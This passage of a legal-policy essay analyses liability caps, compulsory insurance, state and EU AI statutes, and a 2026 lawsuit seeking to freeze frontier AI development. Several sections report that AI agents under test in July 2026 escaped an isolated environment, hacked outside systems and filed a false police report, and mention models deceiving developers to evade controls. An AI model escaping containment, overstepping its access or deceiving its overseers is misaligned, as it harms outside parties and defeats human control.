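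Liability for a serious accident under this system is strict, exclusive and capped. Exclusive means that only the operator is liable, so suppliers and builders do not each need their own insurance. In the American version, a victim can still formally sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance pays. The cap is the total of the first two layers.

Insurers also help to keep nuclear plants safe. Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), explains that American insurers combined their capacity in a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs specialised engineers to inspect the plants regularly and recommend improvements. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one electricity company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the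 company's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the company's top two executives lost their jobs.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the arrangement successful and reports that it has brought the government a modest net income. But no accident has cost enough to reach its upper layers. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $70 million, far below the first layer's limit. The record is good evidence that insurers will enter a dangerous industry if the law limits their losses, but it does not show how victims would fare after a U.S. accident as severe as Chernobyl.

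### A nuclear-style scheme for AI

Trout proposes making developers of frontier models strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define these events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the involvement of biological or other weapons, or an attack on critical infrastructure. Every developer would have to buy insurance against this liability.

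Insurance has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. The $5 billion developer would be paying for protection against losses that would otherwise fall mostly on other people. Trout also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, since they move fastest and spend least on safety. A premium charged before any harm occurs makes the risk harder for an overconfident executive to ignore.

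Suppose the law requires the developer to insure its full liability, and the insurer charges the expected loss under the safety regime it observes. The next table shows the developer's total cost in millions of dollars, including the cost of the regime. A $13.5 billion limit would match the two private layers of nuclear liability cover.

| Safety regime | $13.5 billion insured | $50 billion insured | $200 billion insured |
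|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 145 | 510 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 117.5 | 300 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 213.5 | 250 | 400 |

With nuclear-sized cover, the developer chooses the advanced regime, and with $50 billion or more it chooses the comprehensive one. Insurance can therefore make the developer careful without covering the whole disaster. In this example, any amount above $37.5 billion is enough, which is the same threshold as for a strictly liable developer using its own assets.

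This works only if the insurer can distinguish the three regimes. If it charges the same premium for all of them, the developer buys the insurance and adopts the basic regime. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers closely because there are too few past accidents to price the risk any other way. He also expects them to pay for safety research. A post by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, uses fire insurance to explain why. The owner of a fire-resistant house gains nothing from the protection it gives the houses around it, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. Similarly, a pool that insured every frontier developer would benefit from research that made all their models safer.

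The comparison with nuclear power is limited because a reactor stays where engineers can inspect it, while inspectors can do little about model weights that a developer has already published.

There are also far fewer AI developers than reactor owners to share the cost. If five developers replaced the reactor owners in the second layer, each would owe $2.6 billion towards a $13 billion pool. For a $200 billion pool, each would owe $40 billion, nearly a third of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments. Sharing the cost this way would give each developer a strong reason to want its rivals to be careful, but one disaster might bankrupt several of them.

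### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of the nuclear system call the cap a subsidy, because operators do not pay the full cost of the most expensive accidents. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people who lived near two planned nuclear plants challenged the cap. The trial judge found that the plants would probably not be completed without it, which suggests the protection was valuable to their owner. The Supreme Court upheld the law, relying partly on Congress's promise to act if damages exceeded the cap.

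The same criticism would apply to AI. In the earlier example, a developer expected to earn $150 million from a release after paying for the comprehensive regime, and the release carried $200 million of expected harm. If the developer had to insure the full $200 billion, the premium would be $200 million and it would withhold the model. With a $50 billion cap, the premium would be $50 million and it would release the model. The cap leaves the developer just as careful, but it makes an otherwise unprofitable release profitable. The other $150 million of expected harm falls on victims or taxpayers.

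Trout answers that bankruptcy already limits what companies pay. Without the scheme, the $5 billion developer would bear only $5 million of the $200 million, and other people would bear the remaining $195 million. A $50 billion cap with compulsory insurance would reduce other people's share to $150 million. He adds that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers less active without making them more careful, and that insurers would charge prohibitive premiums if there were no cap.

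This is a good defence of a high cap for a company with few assets. But a cap below what a developer owns would reduce its liability. For example, Anthropic has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a $50 billion cap would substantially reduce the most it could have to pay. Trout therefore says that lawmakers should set the cap well above what the liable companies could pay themselves. His point about activity is also less reassuring than he intends, because less activity may be better for society if a release's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit.

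### What insurers would cover in 2026

A law requiring developers to carry $50 billion of insurance would be useless if no insurer sold that much. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in October 2025, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to cover its own losses. That insurance would cover 0.15% of a $200 billion loss.

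Insurers have not always covered even the losses developers have already suffered. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion the company agreed to pay to settle a copyright case, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company has also promised to compensate some other parties for their losses, with no cap.

In the registration statement it first filed publicly on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned that insurers might lack the expertise as well as the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes its warning that it might not obtain cover for certain AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". Companies selling shares have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk, so the statement does not prove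 that no insurer would offer cover, but it is consistent with OpenAI's difficulty in finding more than $300 million of cover.

Insurers' reluctance to cover AI catastrophes is understandable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses six conditions for an insurable risk, adapted from a 1982 list. They include accidental losses, a limit on the largest possible loss, and a premium acceptable to both insurer and buyer. An AI catastrophe may have no obvious upper limit. A cap would set one, but the insurer would still have to estimate how likely the loss was and work out what premium to charge.

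Insurers are also withdrawing from more ordinary AI risks. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, across 49 states, by mid-2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. Many of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, not the companies that build it. But a hospital or bank that cannot insure itself against a model's mistakes may ask the developer to promise to pay for them.

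Older policies that do not mention AI may still cover some of the losses, and insurers have begun to sell policies written for AI. According to Bloomberg Law, some of the new policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. That exclusion could apply to every frontier model.

The insurance market may improve as insurers learn from failures such as faulty chatbots. Semafor compares AI with cyberattacks in the 2010s, when insurers first lost heavily, then raised their prices, narrowed their cover and learned to model the risk. They learned from a steady supply of moderate losses, which a disaster that has never happened can't provide.

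### The state as insurer

If private insurers will not provide enough cover, a law requiring it would either stop releases or need government support. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that private insurers and the industry bear the first losses and the government bear the rest. In return, the government could require better security, more disclosure and a contribution to the cost. It is in a better position to demand these things before a disaster than afterwards, when it would be under great pressure to help the victims whether or not developers had paid for the protection.

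Trout's plan for government insurance would also return some of the money. Developers would pay fees according to the risks they created, and the government would use the fees to support safety research that developers chose to fund. It would match their contributions by a method called quadratic financing, under which a project receives

total funding = (√contribution₁ + √contribution₂ + …)²

A project receives $4 million if one company gives $4 million, but $16 million if four companies give $1 million each. The method gives more money to research that several developers find useful, which each might otherwise leave to the others.

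A government fee could also account for the risk of human extinction. Private insurers have no financial reason to charge for that risk, because nobody would be left to make a claim, but the government could charge for it to make developers more careful. If extinction is valued at $600 trillion, Posner's minimum figure, a release with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it would carry a fee of $600 million.

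## What the law now requires, and the attempt to stop development in court

Legislatures have so far adopted much milder rules than the compulsory insurance and punitive awards described above. The main American statutes require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and leave liability for a disaster to tort law. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed a duty of care, but the governor vetoed it.

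### The reasonable-care bill in California

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", and they could not have released a model that posed such a risk. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

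The bill was close to ordinary negligence law, except that it would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop a dangerous release before anyone was hurt. Its ban on unreasonably risky releases would also have settled the dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan over whether releasing a model can itself be careless. But the bill set no maximum probability of harm, so a developer whose model had a 0.1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster could still have argued that the model's benefits made the risk reasonable.

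Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, without considering whether people were using them in high-risk settings.

### Published frameworks, audits and defences

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The statute does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

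Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. They choose their own thresholds, so a company could accept a 1% chance of catastrophe without breaking the statute if its framework allowed it.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In Ramakrishnan's example, the comprehensive safety regime costs $150 million more than the advanced one, so this penalty would hardly deter a developer from breaking a promise to adopt the comprehensive regime. A lawsuit after a disaster would worry the developer more, because the plaintiff could show the jury that the developer had broken its own safety rules.

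In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish frameworks, but they must report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. Both states considered forbidding unreasonable risks but ended up requiring companies to disclose how they handle them.

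Illinois's SB 315 is distinctive in requiring audits, which would make it harder for a company to publish a framework and ignore it. But an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework will approve one that follows a lax framework.

California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, applies to lawsuits brought after harm has occurred. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the argument, which Choi also rejected, that an unpredictable model is an independent actor. Developers may still dispute causation and foreseeability, so AB 316 does not make them strictly liable.

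Another California bill, SB 813, would have moved in the opposite direction. In an early version, state-licensed private bodies would have certified developers, who could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The idea resembles Ball's safe harbour and has the same weakness.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers and to restrict or recall a model.

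The Act defines systemic risk by broad effects on areas such as public health and security, and specifies no probability or number of deaths. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code must divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, explain which tiers it finds acceptable, and allow a margin of safety. It may go ahead with developing or selling a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This is a firmer commitment than SB 53 requires, but the company still chooses the tiers.

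The July 2026 break-in may test how far these duties reach. Euronews reported that the EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. This account relies on a summary of the Euronews report in *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), published by Bot Mutiny, a small website that follows AI incidents.

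The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the technology makes defect or causation excessively hard to prove, the victim need only show that the defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

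This is stricter than negligence but does not make developers pay for all the harm they cause. In Ramakrishnan's example, the victims of the 0.1% disaster would still have to argue that a model with the best available safeguards was defective. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. Developers who have published warnings about a danger would find the defence hard to use.

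The directive would also leave much of the loss from a catastrophe uncompensated. It covers death, injury and damage to private property, except property used only for work. If an attack on a power grid killed hospital patients and ruined factory equipment, the patients' families could claim under the directive, but the factory owners could not. When a defect and a third party both contribute to the harm, the third party's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. This helps victims of misuse who can show that the safeguards were defective.

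### Liability proposals in the US Senate

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents. Executives could face prison even when their company could not pay damages, so criminal liability avoids one effect of the judgment-proof problem. But it would also make people much more reluctant to record bad news.

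Two earlier Senate bills differ widely on developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let victims sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Congress had still not regulated AI by 12 November 2026, though Democrats, who had just won control of Congress, were stressing the need for regulation.

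### What the July break-in changes

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026) recounts that OpenAI acknowledged the incident and outside researchers investigated parts of it. Other incidents came to light afterwards. In the November suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that agents also gained access to an Australian government health database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

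Now that an AI agent is publicly known to have left a test and attacked a stranger's computers, no frontier developer can plausibly claim that it could not have foreseen such an incident. This includes developers whose own agents were not involved, because a reasonable company learns from its rivals' accidents.

The incident also changes how much a reasonable developer should spend on containment. Suppose, using invented figures, that before July a developer put the chance of a break-in during a series of tests at 1%, the damage to outsiders at $100 million, and the cost of much stronger isolation at $10 million. The expected harm was $1 million, so the company could decline the precaution under the Hand formula. If the July incident and those that followed raise a sensible estimate of the chance to 20%, the expected harm is $20 million and declining becomes negligent. A single well-documented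 accident can change the answer in this way if people had thought such an accident very unlikely.

A company that lets such a break-in happen again is also in a worse legal position than the first company, because a jury could find that it knowingly disregarded the danger and award punitive damages. The break-in is much weaker evidence about other dangers. It hardly changes the estimated chance that a novice will make a pathogen, and it does not show how often a break-in would become a catastrophe.

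SB 53 also doesn't clearly require developers to report every incident like it. They must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If a break-in only exposes data, they would probably have to report it only under a separate provision, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

### The suit filed on 12 November 2026

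A court order that prevents a catastrophe is worth far more than a claim for damages if the developer cannot pay them. On 12 November, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) asked the San Francisco Superior Court for such an order. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX companies that develop AI.

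According to Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, the plaintiffs want an immediate injunction barring the companies from building or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced models at the time. They also want the court to ban AI systems from directing AI research autonomously. The order would therefore cover internal development as well as release, but would leave existing models on sale.

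Capability is a crude basis for such an order. The order might ban a new model that was slightly better at writing poetry and much harder to misuse, yet it would still allow an existing model that had already attacked other people's computers. The judge would also have to decide how to compare two models when one is better at biology and the other at programming. The plaintiffs could answer that they want to stop all improvements because nobody can reliably pick out the safe ones in advance.

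The suit brings one claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a court can order a company to stop such a practice or not to begin one it proposes. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under it. They can prove that a practice is unlawful by showing that it violates another law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

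The plaintiffs rely mainly on public nuisance law. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property, and it is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The plaintiffs allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property such as computer systems. A private party normally needs a special injury of its own to sue over a public nuisance. The nonprofits may avoid that requirement by suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which plaintiffs can often use to challenge violations they could not sue over directly.

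California courts have applied public nuisance to more than smoky factories and blocked roads. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a court of appeal held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. But that paint was already on the walls and putting children at risk. Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to apply public nuisance to the marketing of opioid painkillers, partly because it did not want to turn the doctrine into a general law about dangerous products. An earlier plaintiff in Hawaii also accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, as he explained in *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* in Scientific American.

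The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. To judge reasonableness, a court compares the seriousness of the harm with the social value of the conduct, much as in a negligence case. In a statement to the press quoted by Common Dreams, Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the suit, said that selling products known to be unsafe "in any respect" is "patently illegal". He can't mean this literally. Car makers know that their cars will kill people, and the law still lets them sell cars because the benefits are large and people accept the remaining risk.

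Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times. Bot Mutiny reported that, as of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules on advanced AI and mentioned their companies' voluntary pauses, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). Their statements were not presented as replies to the suit.

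### The companies' own warnings as evidence

The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies and their executives have said. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies quote Dario Amodei's 25% estimate, Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors about the insurance industry's capacity. These statements are better evidence that harm was foreseeable than that a particular model is dangerous.

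Some of the oldest quotations are weak evidence. Sam Altman said in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world." A judge deciding whether to stop a particular model would want to know what Altman believes about the systems OpenAI is building now.

Florida has better material in its own case against OpenAI, which it filed in June 2026. In September it asked the court to stop the company from developing models without independent safeguards and approval. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the state quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, as saying that the company was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. The state also quotes Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train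 models" unless it can make an "extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control.

These two statements are more useful to a court than a percentage because they concern one company's precautions. Altman's also supplies a standard, since a judge could ask OpenAI for the strong case its chief executive considers necessary, without first deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

Hetzscholdt thinks that the nonprofits have good evidence of problems with controlling AI, but a much weaker argument for the court order they want. He objects that they treat not fully understanding a system as being unable to control it. People do not fully understand every drug or aircraft either, and they manage the risks with tests and monitoring. The objection is partly fair, but aircraft makers can show a regulator a long record of failures and repairs, while the agents in July got past the controls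 that were supposed to contain them.

### Who may sue over a danger to everyone

A court must first decide whether the plaintiffs have standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue. A danger to all of humanity does not threaten any plaintiff in particular. In federal court, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury, and speculation about future harm is usually not enough.

Federal judges applied that rule to the Large Hadron Collider. Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who feared it might destroy the Earth, sued the US Department of Energy, CERN and others in Hawaii in March 2008. They argued that American officials had not properly studied the collider's environmental effects, as the National Environmental Policy Act requires for a "major federal action". In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the United States had paid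 less than a tenth of the construction cost and did not control the project. CERN had switched on the collider sixteen days before her decision. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 2010 and added that Wagner's "speculative fear of future harm" did not give him standing. Neither court decided whether the collider was safe.

The nonprofits are better placed because they sued in a state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply, and because they sued the companies whose work they want to stop. But since 2004 a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The four groups told the court that they had diverted resources from other work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten, according to Boston 25 News.

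The nonprofits have a precedent in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which an association of doctors had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy that it believed harmed patients. The California Supreme Court held that this could count as lost money or property if the association was responding to a threat to its mission and had not spent the time on the lawsuit itself. The nonprofits will therefore have to show which projects they gave up and why. They may find it easier to connect their spending to past break-ins than to a possible future extinction.

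Florida does not have this problem with standing, because state law authorises its Attorney General to enforce the state's consumer protection statute in the public interest. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026 and also want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. Even if the nonprofits lose on standing, the states' cases could raise many of the same questions.

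### Proving a harm that has not happened

Courts can prohibit conduct before it causes harm, but they require evidence that the harm is likely. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar because it might injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff seeking an injunction before trial must show that irreparable injury is likely, not just possible. California's state courts use a more flexible test that balances the plaintiff's chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer before trial, but they also won't grant an injunction based on fear alone.

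A requirement that harm be likely, applied literally, would prevent a court from stopping an activity with a 1% chance of killing a million people. Justice Howard Ryan addressed this problem in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois, and experts testified that the ground could sink and release them. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered the company to stop and to dig up the waste, although the state environmental agency had granted permits. Ryan agreed with the result but thought the majority required too high a probability of harm. He thought a court should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is more severe.

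Judge Richard Posner put a similar idea into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A federal court should grant an injunction before trial if

P × H_p > (1 − P) × H_d

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, H_p is the harm the plaintiff will suffer without the injunction, and H_d is the harm the defendant will suffer with it. The injunction formula resembles the Hand formula, except that P measures the strength of the lawsuit rather than the likelihood of an accident, which is included in H_p.

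Suppose a trial is a year away, stopping frontier development until then would cost $50 billion, and the freeze would prevent any catastrophe new models might cause. The table shows how likely the plaintiffs must be to win before the formula favours an injunction, counting harm to the public on both sides.

| Possible catastrophe | Chance during the year | Expected harm | Required chance of winning |
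|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion loss | 0.1% | $1 billion | 98% |
| $1 trillion loss | 1% | $10 billion | 83% |
| $1 trillion loss | 10% | $100 billion | 33% |
| Extinction, valued at $600 trillion | 0.1% | $600 billion | 8% |

To stop development in court, plaintiffs who fear an ordinary catastrophe need to show either a very strong case or a very high risk, but even a weak case might be enough if the feared harm is extinction. If a court treated the loss as infinite, any chance of winning would be enough. Johnson (2009) concluded in *The Black Hole Case*, an article about the collider litigation, that the usual balancing does not work for such a claim.

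He argued that a judge should hear the case without trying to calculate the risk. If courts always defer to experts on questions that only experts understand, nobody outside a laboratory can check a dangerous experiment. A judge can ask whether the people who vouch for the experiment's safety have careers at stake, whether they have had to abandon earlier arguments, and whether their organisation made it hard to raise doubts.

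This method would produce different results for CERN and for AI developers. CERN's physicists agreed that the collider was safe, although they kept changing their reasons, which counts against them. Some of the people who build frontier models openly say that their models may not be safe. Employees have also resigned over safety, and agents have escaped from tests that were meant to contain them. A court applying Johnson's questions would therefore have much more reason to hear the AI case in full. But this is not evidence that the next model will cause a disaster, or that freezing five companies would prevent one if their rivals carried on.

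A court may be able to require precautions without stopping development. In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), a company was dumping waste that contained asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied nearby towns with drinking water. The appeals court found that the evidence did not show harm to health was more likely than not, but that the danger was serious enough to require a remedy. It let the plant keep running and gave the company a reasonable time to move its dumping onto land. A judge in San Francisco could similarly let development continue while requiring stronger isolation for tests, which would address the danger the plaintiffs have the best evidence for.

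### Whether a judge should decide

The judges in *Reserve Mining* were enforcing a choice Congress had already made when it passed a law about pollution that endangers health. The San Francisco court lacks that advantage, because no statute directs a California court to stop AI models that pose a small chance of catastrophe. When Judge Gillmor dismissed *Sancho*, she similarly noted that the environmental statute was not meant to give citizens a general opportunity to air objections to policy.

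The companies will probably argue that California's legislature has considered catastrophic AI risk and chosen disclosure. It passed SB 53 after the governor vetoed SB 1047, and an injunction would go much further than either. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), plaintiffs cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to attack conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted. But the nonprofits have a good answer, at least as a matter of legal doctrine. The California Supreme Court distinguished permitting conduct from merely failing to prohibit it, and SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework without permitting them to release a model that endangers the public.

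A judge might still decline to act. California courts sometimes refuse to apply the Unfair Competition Law when the remedy would require them to settle complicated economic policy. A court of appeal did so in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a dispute over how an insurer paid for medical care. Stopping the country's leading AI companies would raise questions about medicine, national defence and competition with China. Lawyers were already urging caution about suits to prevent an AI catastrophe, according to the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*

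The argument for courts to defer to another branch of government is stronger when that branch is dealing with the danger. President Trump has mostly encouraged the companies to police themselves, but they cannot easily agree to slow down. Bot Mutiny notes that a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company of illegally agreeing to do so. The same companies could therefore be sued both for continuing development and for agreeing to stop. Legislators can remove that conflict by imposing one rule on every company, while a court can't impose a rule on companies that nobody has sued.

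Florida's motion would let OpenAI continue development if an independent third party approved its safeguards. Three days before Florida filed, OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most capable models and promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). In practice, the motion would change who decides when those safeguards are good enough. A judge could take that decision away from the company without ruling on the probability of catastrophe, but would need to find a competent reviewer and tell the reviewer what standard to apply. Even then, the Florida statute provides for injunctions effective throughout the state, and OpenAI develops its models mainly elsewhere. The motion was still pending in mid-November.
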